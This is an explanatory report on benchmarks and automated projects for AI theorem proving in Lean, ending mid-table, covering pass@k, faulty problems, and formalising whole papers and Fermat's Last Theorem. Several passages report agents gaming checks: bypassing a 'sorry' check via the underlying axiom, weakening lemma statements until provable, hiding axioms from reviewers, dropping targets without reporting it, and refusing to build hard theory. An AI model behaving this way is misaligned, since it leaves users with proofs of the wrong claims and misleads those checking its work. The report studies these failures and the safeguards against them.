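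An argument that a policy is fair, or that a historical event had a certain cause, usually has no agreed formal version. A translator could define "fair" in a way that makes the conclusion provable, and Lean would accept the proof. Translating the argument might still help people see which assumptions it needs, but they often disagree about those assumptions or about the meaning of "fair", and Lean can't settle those disagreements.

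## Measuring how well AI systems prove theorems

A failed proof attempt is better evidence against a claim if the prover rarely fails to prove true claims. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that different systems attempt under stated rules. Lean checks the proofs, and an almost finished proof gets no credit. The scores still depend on what each system was given, how much computing it could use, and whether the problems were formalized correctly.

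### What the system has to do

In most benchmarks, the system gets a formal statement and has to replace the placeholder `sorry` with a proof. Competition and exam problems suit this format because Mathlib already has most of the definitions they need.

Other tests use gaps in proofs from real projects. For *SorryDB* (2026), Letson, Sarra and colleagues collected `sorry`s from 78 public Lean projects. Some stand for a whole proof and others for one step of a proof. To fill one, a system may have to understand definitions that exist only in that project.

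A system can also start from ordinary mathematical text and write both the formal statement and the proof. Lean alone cannot grade this task, because it checks only the proof.

The most demanding tests require the system to build missing theory. In *AutoformBench* (2026), Arnal, Rammal and colleagues chose theorems from 24 advanced textbooks, courses and papers, mostly on material that Mathlib does not cover directly. The system receives the formal statement, the definitions needed to state it, and the informal proof. It must supply every other definition and lemma that the formal proof needs. Human experts wrote all the formal statements, so AutoformBench does not test the translation of statements, despite its name.

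### Counting attempts with pass@k

A language model may fail at a problem once and solve it on the next try. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. To estimate it, researchers run n attempts, where n is at least k, count the c attempts that succeed, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k).

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, so the fraction is the share of groups of k attempts that contain only failures. The benchmark score is the average of this estimate over the problems.

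Suppose 2 of 10 attempts at a problem succeed. For k = 1, the estimate is 1 − 8/10, or 20%. For k = 5, there are 252 possible groups of five attempts, and 56 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. For k = 9, it is 100%, because any nine of the ten attempts include a success. That last estimate rests on very little evidence, so the number of attempts, n, should be well above k.

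The formula with C(n, k) avoids the bias of a common shortcut, which takes 20% as the true success rate and calculates 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The shortcut gives estimates that are too low on average, because errors in the estimated rate don't cancel when it is raised to a power.

Pass@5 also cannot be calculated from pass@1 alone. For example, on a benchmark with two problems, a system that solves each in 2 of 10 attempts has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@5 of 78%. A system that solves one problem in 4 of 10 attempts and never solves the other has the same pass@1, but its pass@5 is only 49%.

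Lean can check which of k formal proof attempts worked, so pass@k measures how often a user would get a working proof from k attempts. With informal answers, someone would still have to find the right one among the k.

### Why scores with different budgets are not comparable

An attempt can be a single reply or several days of work. Letson and colleagues found that Gemini Flash 3 filled 10.8% of the gaps with one reply per gap and 20.5% with 32 separate replies per gap. When the model could read Lean's error messages and correct itself, it filled 27.9% with at most 16 replies per gap. A library search tool raised this to 30.3%.

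The difference is larger on AutoformBench. At pass@1, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 6 of 230 tasks when it had to answer in one reply without tools, and 163 when it could run Lean, search Mathlib and revise its work. Extra attempts with tools added little. When Arnal and colleagues ran the same model three times on 72 tasks, it solved 43 or 44 in each run and 45 different tasks in total. For an agent like this, the spending limit within an attempt matters more than the number of attempts.

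The budget can also change which model solves more tasks. Each time a model's conversation grows too long, the model continues from a summary. Before the first summary, Claude Sonnet 5 had solved 106 of the 341 tasks and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had solved 79. By the end of the runs, DeepSeek had solved 180 and Sonnet had solved 152.

Spending more has a similar effect. In December 2025, Logical Intelligence reported that its prover had solved 637 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from the Putnam competition, at a cost of up to $377 per problem. By January, the company reported 668 solved, at up to $1,012 each. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that the prover solved all 672 in August 2026. The company first allowed $100 per problem, then raised the limit in stages for the problems that remained, and the most expensive one cost $1,469. The prover may also have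 improved between these reports.

Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a leaderboard for graduate-level problems, provides a cleaner comparison. Vals AI tested the same company's prover on 100 problems, and it proved 99 with a limit of $75 per problem. With a limit of $500, it proved all 100, and the extra proof cost $113. The prover had failed that problem in three more attempts at the lower limit, so its success at the higher limit is unlikely to be luck.

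### From school competitions to missing theory

| Benchmark | Problems | Source | Test of success | Leading reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 488 | school competitions, up to the International Olympiad | Lean accepts the proof | 100%, Leanstral 1.5, July 2026 |
| PutnamBench | 672 | Putnam competition | Lean accepts the proof | 672, Aleph Prover, August 2026 |
| FATE-X | 100 | doctoral-level algebra | Lean accepts the proof | 43, DeepSeek V4 Flash, 2026 |
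| ProofBench | 100 private | graduate exams and textbooks | Lean accepts a proof submitted within 40 turns | 100%, four systems, October 2026 |
| SorryDB | 1,000, from a pool of 5,663 | gaps in real Lean projects | the project compiles with the gap filled | 30.3%, Gemini Flash 3 agent, January 2026 tasks |
| Lean Eval | grows over time | hard theorems, mostly with known proofs | Comparator accepts the proof | 264 solved, Axiom Prover, September 2026 |
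| AutoformBench | 341 | advanced textbooks, courses and papers | Comparator and nanoda accept the proof | 281, GPT-6 Astra, November 2026 |

The competition benchmarks no longer separate the best provers. When PutnamBench appeared in July 2024, George Tsoukalas, one of its developers, told the Lean forum that the methods tested had solved 1 of its 640 Lean problems. Two years later, Leanstral 1.5 solved 587 of 672 problems, and Aleph Prover, which had solved 668 by January 2026, solved all 672. Logical Intelligence, the developer of Aleph Prover, spent about $74 per problem, or almost $50,000 in all. Aleph Prover's longest proof was 7,598 lines long.

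FATE is a series of algebra tests. The Decoder's *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks and catches real bugs* describes FATE-H as master's level and FATE-X as doctoral level, with questions about groups and rings. Mistral AI reports that Leanstral scored 87% on FATE-H and 34% on FATE-X. Part of the gap may come from unfamiliar definitions, since 38% of the FATE-X tasks introduce new ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 43% on FATE-X in Moalla and colleagues' loop.

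ProofBench shows how quickly a hard test can become easy. *FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, March 2026) reported on the original version, which had 200 problems in subjects such as analysis, probability and logic. The best of 13 models, Claude Opus 4.5, proved 33.5% of them. By 29 October, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Aleph Prover had each proved all 100 problems in the private part of a revised version, and GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon had each proved 99. Sonnet 5.5 cost only $0.56 per problem, and GPT-6.1 Sol only $0.23.

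Vals AI warns against comparing scores on the revised version with earlier ones. But the revision alone probably doesn't explain the rise, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from February, scored only 26% on the new version. The order of the top seven means little. A system that could prove 99% of such problems would get all 100 right about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

The SorryDB result is hard to compare with these because the models are older. The highest possible score is also unknown, since some of the gaps may be unprovable. All the systems together filled 35.7% of the gaps. A fixed list of ordinary Lean tactics filled 8.4%, including some that no language model filled. Claude Opus 4.5 filled slightly fewer, 7.8%, with one reply per gap.

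Lean Eval is an open competition. According to lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, anyone may submit a proof, and it counts if Comparator accepts it. The entrants therefore have no common budget. ByteDance's Seed Prover led with 45 problems solved on 1 June 2026, and by 2 September lean-eval listed Axiom Prover first with 264. The organisers add problems over time, so the increase does not measure progress on a fixed set. They also usually left out any problem that Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, could solve with one query. This makes Aristotle look weaker than it would on problems chosen without this filter.

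High scores on ProofBench do not always carry over to AutoformBench:

| Model | ProofBench, at most 40 turns | AutoformBench, at most $200 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99% | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95% | 53% |
| Kimi K3 | 87% | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 58% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54% | 53% |

Claude Fable 5 is far ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on ProofBench, but they are almost level on AutoformBench. The two benchmarks use different problems and set different limits. A limit on turns favours models that do a lot in each turn, even if they are expensive, while a limit on spending favours cheap models that take many turns. On the 129 AutoformBench tasks that all nine tested models solved, DeepSeek typically took about seven times as many turns as the model that needed the fewest for that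 task. Fable typically cost more than eight times as much as the cheapest model, which was usually DeepSeek.

AutoformBench did not include the newest Claude models or Gemini 4 Argon, so its leader may already be out of date.

### Why missing theory matters more than the field

GPT-6 Astra solved 281 of the 341 AutoformBench tasks, and the next best model, Claude Opus 5, solved 211. No model solved 59 of them. Weaker models seldom solved tasks that stronger ones missed, which suggests that the models' strengths do not lie in different branches of mathematics. In 30 of the 36 possible pairs of models, the stronger one solved at least 95% of the tasks that the weaker one had solved. The other eight models together solved only one task that Astra missed.

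Arnal and colleagues conclude that the ability to build missing theory matters more than the field of mathematics. In Astra's accepted solutions, supporting definitions and lemmas made up 94% of the code that the proofs relied on, and the proofs of the graders' theorems made up the other 6%. A typical solution was 300 lines long and contained 20 new lemmas and three new definitions. The longer Astra's solution was, the fewer models had solved the task, with a rank correlation of −0.84 (where −1 is a perfect inverse ordering).

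Seeing the informal proof made little difference. In a separate comparison, Claude Opus 5 solved 204 tasks with the textbook and 200 without it, while Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 136 and 133. Arnal and colleagues attribute this to the models' extensive prior knowledge of mathematics. The models needed feedback from Lean, however. On the sample of 72 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved only four when it could neither run test code nor compile the project, compared with 43 or 44 otherwise.

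Success rates varied by field. Astra solved all 25 tasks in high-dimensional statistics but only 11 of the 27 on elliptic curves, and the other models also did much better on the statistics. This may be because Mathlib has more of what the statistics proofs need. We can't tell from a solution's length whether Mathlib lacked the needed theory or the theorem was hard, since either could make a proof long.

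### Faulty problems

A benchmark can contain any of the mistakes that people and AI systems make when they write formal statements. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman searched five benchmarks for such mistakes. The benchmarks comprised 13 datasets with a total of 10,318 problems, counting different released versions separately.

Their programs look for risky expressions, such as a division whose denominator might be zero. A program then tries to prove from the hypotheses that the risk cannot arise, and gives a warning if it fails. Other programs look for a counterexample, contradictory hypotheses, or an axiom that could make the problem trivial. The search produced 4,833 findings, including 398 defects that a machine could certify. The table gives results for some of the datasets.

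| Dataset | Problems | All findings | Certified defects | Certified defects per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 | 2.5 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 | 64.0 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 82 | 5 | 1.3 |
| ProofNet#, a corrected version | 371 | 67 | 1 | 0.3 |
| miniF2F, one Lean 4 version | 488 | 135 | 6 | 1.2 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 | 1.0 |

ProverBench's high rate comes almost entirely from 199 findings about axioms, which a prover could cite instead of proving the claim. One problem can have several findings, and many warnings are false alarms, so the totals are not counts of bad problems. A language model reviewed the ProverBench warnings and dismissed 35% of them, none of which were confirmed defects. The checking programs also miss defects, because they cannot tell whether a harmless-looking statement has the wrong meaning.

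One FormalMath problem concerns a sequence a₁, a₂, a₃, … For every positive whole number n, the terms a_d, taken over all divisors d of n, add up to 2ⁿ. The solver must prove that n divides a_n. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that the Lean version does not exclude n = 0. Mathlib gives 0 an empty set of divisors, so for n = 0 the hypothesis becomes 0 = 1, and the whole problem has a one-line proof:

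```lean
theorem algebra_56552 (a : ℕ → ℕ)
    (ha : ∀ n, ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) :
    ∀ n, n ∣ a n := absurd (ha 0) (by simp)
```

The repair must exclude 0 from the conclusion as well as the hypothesis. Otherwise a prover would have to show that 0 divides a₀, which is true only if a₀ is 0, and the corrected hypothesis does not constrain a₀.

Defects in problem statements can lower or raise a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable problems and gave both versions to two provers. Neither prover solved any of the original versions, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three of the corrected ones and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Statements that are too weak raise scores, and provers did worse on ProofNet after people had repaired such statements.

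The two effects can cancel out. Suppose a prover can solve half of all sound problems, and a benchmark of 100 contains 10 impossible problems and 10 trivial ones. The prover solves 40 of the 80 sound problems and all the trivial ones, so it scores 50%, the same as its rate on sound problems. A prover that can solve 90% of sound problems would score only 82% on the same benchmark.

Different versions of a benchmark may not be equally hard. One miniF2F problem defines a ∗ b = aᵇ + bᵃ and asks for a proof that 2 ∗ 6 = 100. In Harmonic's version, the problem is just to prove that 2⁶ + 6² = 100. But another problem in that version also requires a proof of when the two sides of an inequality are equal, which older versions leave out. Papers often don't record which version they used.

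Human review is the main remedy, but reviewers can be wrong about what counts as a defect. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticise a ProofNet linear algebra exercise for omitting the condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional, which they call essential. The theorem is true without it because, by the axiom of choice, every subspace has a complement. The omission only makes the result more general. Language models can help choose what people should review. In a test on 92 problems, GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the known mismatches in meaning, but only about a quarter of the mismatches it reported were real.

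Provers also find mistakes in benchmarks. Aleph Prover, which had both the original English problems and the Lean statements, proposed corrections to 28 PutnamBench problems. People at Logical Intelligence checked the corrections, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all of them. The 672 problems that Aleph eventually solved may therefore differ slightly from those that earlier provers attempted.

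Sometimes the mistake is in the source text. One AutoformBench task comes from a book on submodular functions, which assign values to sets in a way that models diminishing returns. The printed formula for a function's smallest value omits two factors of ½. For a set with one element and value −1, where the empty set has value 0, the printed formula gives −1 − 1 = −2 instead of the correct −½ − ½ = −1. The reviewers corrected the formula before giving the task to any model.

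### Leaked solutions, version changes and weak checks

A model that has seen a solution during training may remember it instead of finding a proof. PutnamBench omits proofs from its release to reduce this risk, but people can still publish solutions elsewhere. Vals AI keeps the problems for its leaderboard private, which protects better against leaks but prevents outsiders from checking every statement for mistakes.

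Another remedy is to test on new problems. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that the company's prover had solved 8 of the 12 problems by the end of the contest on 6 December, and solved the other four in the following days. No solutions could have been in its training data on the day of the contest. SorryDB's developers plan to collect new gaps every six months, each still unfilled in its own project. AutoformBench is now public, so later models may train on its tasks.

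A solution can leak more directly if the system has internet access. The language models on ProofBench have no web access, but Vals AI could not turn off Aristotle's and found that it had searched the web on 60 of the 100 problems. Aristotle solved 86 problems overall, including all 40 on which it did not search and 46 of the 60 on which it did. This suggests that it searched mainly when a problem was hard, but it could still have found some answers online.

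Changes to Lean and Mathlib can make a benchmark easier or harder, or stop it compiling. The original ProofNet spelled out the definition of a "perfect" set of points because Mathlib had none. A later version uses Mathlib's own definition, which comes with many lemmas. Mathematicians treat the two definitions as the same, but a prover given the older one must prove that they agree before it can use those lemmas. Lean Eval supports two versions of Lean. As lean-eval's *Lean Eval* explains, every statement must compile on both, but no test checks that it means the same thing on each.

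The remedy is to record the exact versions of Lean and its library and keep them fixed. Anyone who moves a benchmark to a new version can compare each statement with the old one and prove the two equivalent where a definition has changed. Vals AI checked Aristotle's proofs with Lean 4.28 and the language models' proofs with 4.25.2, so entrants on the same leaderboard had different versions of the library.

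A benchmark also needs a strict proof check. Before Lean 4.20, a bug in the `apply?` tactic could let a file compile without errors even though Lean had never sent the theorem to the kernel. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. Running `#print axioms` on those theorems would have exposed the problem, because Lean had not recorded any theorem under those names. In SorryDB, agents got past a check for the word `sorry` by using the axiom behind it directly. Letson and colleagues added a script to catch this and recommend stronger tools for future versions.

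Arnal and colleagues write that many leading models tend to cheat, so AutoformBench copies only the model's proof files into a clean project and runs Comparator and nanoda there.

Careful testers can disagree about which proofs to accept. Vals AI used to reject proofs that relied on the tactic `native_decide`, which calls Lean's compiler. It now accepts them because it had not forbidden the tactic in its instructions. The change affected one result for each of seven models, enough to alter the rankings near the top.

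Some failures have little to do with mathematics. ProofBench counts a proof only if the model formally submits it within 40 turns. Nearly all the proofs DeepSeek V4 submits are correct, but it scores only 16% because it rarely submits one.

The people who run a prover can also influence its result. In a Lean forum discussion of a system's results on Putnam problems, one participant asked whether its developers had chosen the settings before or after seeing the problems. A single run with settings chosen in advance is good evidence of what the system can do alone, but if people kept adjusting the settings after each failure, the result is partly due to their work.

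### What a reported score must state

- The benchmark and the exact version of it, with the versions of Lean and Mathlib.
- The model and its settings, who ran the test, and whether they chose the settings before seeing the problems.
- What the system had besides the formal statement, such as an informal proof, Lean's error messages, library search or the internet.
- The limit on attempts, turns, tokens or money for each problem, and whether the reported cost includes failed attempts.
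- The number of problems solved, the total, and the number of complete runs.
- The axioms allowed, and the program that compared each finished proof with the original statement.
- Whether solutions were public before the model's training ended, and which faulty statements anyone corrected or removed.

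## Formalising whole papers and large theorems automatically

A benchmark usually gives a prover one theorem at a time. A research paper or textbook may contain hundreds of definitions and lemmas that depend on one another, and a full formalisation must fit them together in one Lean project. In the projects described here, mathematicians had already written the proofs in ordinary language. The AI systems had to translate them into Lean, fill in the skipped steps, and build whatever theory Mathlib lacked.

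### From a text to a Lean project

The work starts with a plan, often called a blueprint, that lists the definitions and lemmas and records which results each proof needs. This small plan uses the earlier definition of an even number:

```lean
theorem even_plus_even {a b : Nat}
    (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) : IsEven (a + b) := by sorry

theorem even_sum_three {a b c : Nat}
    (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) (hc : IsEven c) :
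    IsEven (a + b + c) :=
  even_plus_even (even_plus_even ha hb) hc
```

Lean lets a proof cite a theorem whose own proof is still missing and marked with `sorry`, so two agents can work on the two proofs at once. In a large project, software keeps the statements in a graph, with an arrow from each result to the results it uses. The graph must have no cycles, because a result cannot be used to prove itself, even indirectly.

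Before agents put much effort into proofs, a person or a separate agent should check that the main statements match the source. The system then assigns lemmas one by one, starting with those that don't depend on unproved results. After Lean checks a proof, the system merges it into the shared project and rebuilds the project, because two changes that compile separately may conflict. If a lemma is false or too hard, an agent corrects its statement or splits it up. Proofs that used the old statement may then need repair.

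Textbooks are easier to plan from than research papers. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that a textbook already breaks its argument into small steps, while a paper may leave steps out or contain errors.

### How long runs go wrong

Zhang and colleagues think the main obstacle is keeping agents coherent over many hours, rather than proving individual lemmas. An agent that can't prove a lemma may change the lemma's statement until it can. After a few of these changes, the project may contain a valid proof of something other than the paper's theorem.

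LeanMarathon has several safeguards against a formalisation drifting from its source. Before proving begins, one agent compares each target theorem's official wording with the blueprint and the Lean statement. This agent cannot edit anything, so it can't fix a mismatch by changing the target. Each proving agent may edit only the part of the file around its own lemma. A program also checks that the Lean proof uses the lemmas cited in the English proof sketch. This check detects when a proof departs from the planned one, but it would miss a lemma whose English and Lean versions cite the same results and mean different things.

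A wrong definition can do more damage than a wrong lemma, as Rammal and colleagues found with AutoformBot, a system built at Meta for formalising textbooks. Some of its agents gave a complicated object, such as a manifold (a curved space of any dimension), a much simpler definition, and many later results then depended on it. A program traces everything a result depends on, and language-model judges use this record when grading it. Stricter review reduced the cheating, but agents then hid axioms in subtler ways.

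Agents also lose track of the work. AutoformBot's planning agent got worse over dozens of rounds, writing vague instructions and dropping difficult targets without reporting it. Other agents kept retrying strategies that had already failed. Rammal and colleagues therefore assign a new agent to study each failure and write a guide, which the next agent must read before making another attempt.

Repairs can also undo earlier progress. *M2F* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that prevents this. While filling in proofs, the system counts the Lean errors and `sorry`s in the file it is editing. It keeps an edit only if the errors decrease, or if they stay the same and the `sorry`s decrease. If a file has no errors and five `sorry`s, the system keeps an edit that leaves no errors and four `sorry`s, but rejects one that leaves one error and three `sorry`s. Because every accepted edit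 must meet this condition, the system can't cycle back to an earlier version. The rule doesn't check meaning, so M2F finalises all the statements before this stage, and people check them.

Missing theory is harder to guard against. AutoformBot's agents often refused to build large pieces of theory, saying it would be too difficult. Letting them ask for a task to be split up helped. Zhang and colleagues designed LeanMarathon for papers whose background Mathlib already covers.

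### Measured runs on textbooks and papers

M2F formalised 479 pages in about three weeks: 312 from a real analysis textbook, 140 from Rockafellar's *Convex Analysis*, and 27 from research papers. The resulting 153,853 lines of Lean compile without errors. Experts compared each theorem and lemma statement with the source text, and every statement passed. M2F then filled all 875 proof gaps.

Wang and colleagues also tested M2F with parts removed, using a sample from each source. On the real analysis sample, M2F still filled every gap when it could not revise its plan for a proof. On the research-paper sample, it filled 47% of the gaps, compared with 100% for the full system. With only Lean's error messages as feedback, it filled 14%.

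In a separate test on FATE-H, the set of master's-level algebra problems, M2F proved 96 of 100. One of the four problems it failed had an unprovable formal statement. The language models that Wang and colleagues used to check the statement, including GPT-5.2 Pro, had not detected this.

AutoformBot tackled a broader range of material. It formalised 2,855 of 4,007 statements from 26 textbooks, or 71%, using mainly Claude Opus 4.6. Each book took about a week. People sent at most a few messages of general advice a day, and for some books none at all. The cost depended heavily on the subject:

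| Textbook | Statements formalised | Lines of Lean per formalised statement | Tokens per formalised statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real Analysis | 175 of 177 | 13 | 3 million |
| Number Theory I | 460 of 576 | 119 | 34 million |
| Algebraic Topology I | 110 of 171 | 183 | 94 million |
| Lie Groups | 74 of 185 | 684 | 613 million |
| All 26 books | 2,855 of 4,007 | 169 | 64 million |

The token figures include tokens used on statements that AutoformBot failed to formalise. The hardest statements usually needed theory that neither Mathlib nor the book developed. Rammal and colleagues stopped work on a book once each further success required far more computing than the last.

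A statement counts as formalised in AutoformBot's 71% if its own proof is complete, even if that proof relies on another lemma with a `sorry`. Agents could also assume results that the book itself did not prove, so the share fully proved from the axioms may be lower. Three language-model judges decided whether each statement was faithful to the book. Human experts agreed with the automatic grading on the one book they inspected, which is encouraging but weak evidence about the other 25.

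Rammal and colleagues tested which parts of AutoformBot mattered by rerunning it on a combinatorics book with 39 targets, stopping each run at 600 million tokens. The full system completed 77% of the targets. This fell to 64% without the planning agent's updates, 57% without the agents that study failures, and 51% without the check of targets after each merge. The choice of model also mattered. In another test on the same book, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 92% of the targets with 1.2 billion tokens, twice as many as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

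LeanMarathon worked from less text, but that text lacked a textbook's detailed steps. Human researchers specified seven target theorems from two papers on Erdős problems. In three autonomous runs, LeanMarathon proved all seven, with 258 lemmas and theorems in total and no `sorry`. Harmonic's prover Aristotle, working as a single agent, failed on both papers after tens of hours. This supports the case for dividing the work among agents, but the two systems also differ in other ways, and two papers are a small sample.

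### Sphere packing: finishing a human project

In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that an arrangement called the E8 lattice is the densest way to pack equal spheres in eight dimensions. In early 2026 Gauss, an AI system from the company Math Inc., completed a formal proof in Lean, finishing a project that mathematicians, including Viazovska, had begun by hand. Rammal and colleagues class the formalisation as a hybrid of manual and automatic work.

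This shows that an AI system can finish a large project that people started. It is weaker evidence that the system could have planned the project and chosen the definitions itself. Gauss is also a closed commercial product, and Zhang and colleagues complain that outsiders do not know how such systems organise their work.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. A solution with a prime exponent p would define an elliptic curve, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ), known as a Frey curve. Wiles's argument, which he completed with Richard Taylor, shows that this curve must be modular, meaning it corresponds to a highly symmetric function called a modular form. Theorems by Barry Mazur and Kenneth Ribet then imply that a modular form of a certain simple type exists.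 No modular forms of that type exist, so there is no solution.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes day by day how Claude formalised the theorem's proof. The run began in the early hours of 7 August 2026, and Claude proved the last open statement at 10 p.m. on 17 August, just under eleven days later. This excludes the time spent on earlier attempts. According to Anthropic, the agents in those attempts lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively, though their work supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, not counting generated boilerplate.

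The project succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab, a laboratory at Columbia University, built with collaborators (DAPLab, 2026). DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) attributes the earlier failures to lost dependencies and duplicated work. The platform keeps the graph of statements outside any agent's memory, so an agent can see what still needs a proof. It also stores a plain-language description of each statement, which helps agents find and reuse earlier results. It keeps statements and proofs in separate files, which saves compiling time.

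The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* goes further and calls the platform the only thing that changed between failure and success. Anthropic's account does not establish this, because it reports no controlled comparison and the agents also had a new setup for working together.

#### Checking the lemmas and the whole

Dozens of Claude agents worked in parallel. Other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before one tried to prove it. On the last morning, an agent approved a false lemma because it had argued that a case worked instead of calculating it. Another agent did the calculation and found a counterexample before any agent had started on a proof.

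That evening, an agent objected to a different lemma that Claude had approved. The lemma cancelled a multiplication in a setting where different points can have the same multiple. Similarly, on a clock, doubling takes both 1 o'clock and 7 o'clock to 2 o'clock. Neither lemma could have made the finished proof wrong, but agents could have spent hours trying to prove something false.

The agents were poor at estimating how long their work would take. On the fifth morning, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, but they finished it that night. Later, they completed a step estimated at weeks in a little over two hours, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the difficult part.

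When Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved, the proof still needed an end-to-end check, because the platform compiles each proof separately and assumes the statements it depends on. If lemma A relied on B and B relied on A, each could pass even though neither had been proved. Anthropic's team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform the next morning and built them as a single Lean project the day after. Comparator and nanoda later accepted the result.

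Kevin Buzzard, who leads the human project to formalise the same theorem, also looked for cheating after compiling the code. The Next Web reports that he asked an agent to list every line that was not part of a definition or a proof. He inspected the hundred or so lines it found and saw only a tactic written for convenience.

#### What people contributed

Anthropic reports that people wrote no mathematics or Lean during the run except the one-line statement of the theorem. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia developed Prove2Me, occasionally set priorities, with messages such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority." People also designed the system, replaced it when it failed, and organised the final checks. The mathematical ideas came from the published literature.

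The proof also used earlier formal work besides Mathlib. Its opening steps follow the plan of Buzzard's project at Imperial College London. Claude adapted 106 files from that project and from an earlier formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem for regular prime exponents. These are a tiny share of the roughly 60,000 files, but they include some of the machinery for Wiles's argument. As Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains, the new argument about Frey curves covers only prime exponents from 17 upwards, and the regular-primes formalisation covers the smaller odd primes.

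Claude followed Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's 1995 account of Wiles's proof, while Buzzard's team is formalising a more modern proof.

### Comparing the time and labour

| Project | What people did | What the AI system did |
|---|---|---|
| M2F | checked the theorem statements against the source | wrote the statements and proofs |
| AutoformBot | chose the books, sent occasional advice, inspected one book | planned the work, wrote and graded the statements and proofs |
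| LeanMarathon | specified the target theorems | planned, proved and repaired the rest |
| Sphere packing | began the formalisation by hand | completed it |
| Fermat | stated the theorem, set some priorities, organised the final checks | planned, stated and proved the supporting results |

Earlier formalisations of famous theorems took years. Thomas Hales and his collaborators worked from 2003 to 2014 on a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres in three-dimensional space (Bailey, 2026, *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*).

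Buzzard's project has a five-year grant of £1 million, which runs until September 2029 according to Imperial College London's *Fermat’s Last Theorem*. Claude's eleven days of work can't be compared directly with those five years because the two projects differ in scope. In *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, Buzzard (2026) says his aim for 2026 is a detailed proof that Fermat's Last Theorem follows from a precise list of theorems known in the 1980s. Claude went further by proving everything down to the axioms, but only in the special cases it needed. Buzzard's team is also writing general results for Mathlib that other people can read and use.

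Nobody has published the cost of the Fermat run, which produced about six billion output tokens. The Next Web calculates that those tokens would cost $300,000 at the list price of Claude Fable 5.1, a model that Anthropic considers roughly comparable to the one it used. The actual cost could be quite different, because Anthropic doesn't pay list prices and the calculation leaves out input tokens, staff, compiling and the failed attempts.

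Individuals may be able to complete smaller projects. Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem in three days. The theorem states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

Rammal and colleagues estimate that AutoformBot already costs less per line of Lean than human experts do. But measuring cost per line favours long-winded code, and they acknowledge that experts write better Lean. The projects do not report how many hours people spent checking statements, which may become most of the human work as proving gets cheaper.

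### From a finished proof to a usable library

Buzzard thinks the Fermat formalisation adds nothing to mathematics, since he was already 99.9% sure that Wiles's proof was correct. He was impressed, though, that AI agents had formalised thousands of pages of literature, and that each layer was sound enough to support the next. Other mathematicians would still find it hard to build on the result.

About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude what might keep the code out of Mathlib, and published the answer. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word. A fifth of the lines are copies, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. The duplication is partly due to each agent working on its own theorem in isolation, which also made the run fast. Anthropic removed the agents' comments before publishing the code because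 they mixed mathematics with project notes.

The theorems have limited use elsewhere. For instance, the code proves only as much of Ribet's theorem as Fermat's Last Theorem requires, and the documentation warns against citing it as a formalisation of the general theorem. Mathlib's maintainers want the general version so that nobody has to prove it again for each new application.

Maintenance is also expensive. Moving the project from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching Mathlib, changed 26% of the main proof files, and 19% needed individual repairs. A full build takes almost six hours on 96 processor cores. AI agents can make such repairs, but someone has to pay for the computing each time Lean changes.

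Rammal and colleagues built AutoformBot's library by formalising each textbook separately, so two books may define the same object differently. People must still choose the order of the books and reconcile the definitions.

Even well-written AI code would have to wait for a reviewer. The Next Web reports that Mathlib has about 3,000 open proposals for changes, more than 600 of them active in its review queue. Mathlib does not accept reviews by AI, and its human reviewers are reluctant to review AI-generated code because most of what they receive is poor. Claude itself suggested that people write new Mathlib versions of the missing theory and use the Fermat files only as a reference.

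## What a closed loop without human help would demonstrate

The formalisations of Fermat's Last Theorem and sphere packing started from proofs mathematicians had already found. Some developers now claim that their systems can take an open question and reach a checked answer without human help. Judging such a claim requires knowing which parts of the work people did.

The work consists of choosing a problem, finding an argument, stating the claim formally, proving it, running a checker, and correcting the argument if the check fails. A run is a closed loop if the AI system does everything from the formal statement onwards without human help. The system may also find the argument or even choose the problem.

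### Grades of autonomy

| Grade | What people supply | What the system supplies | What success shows |
|---|---|---|---|
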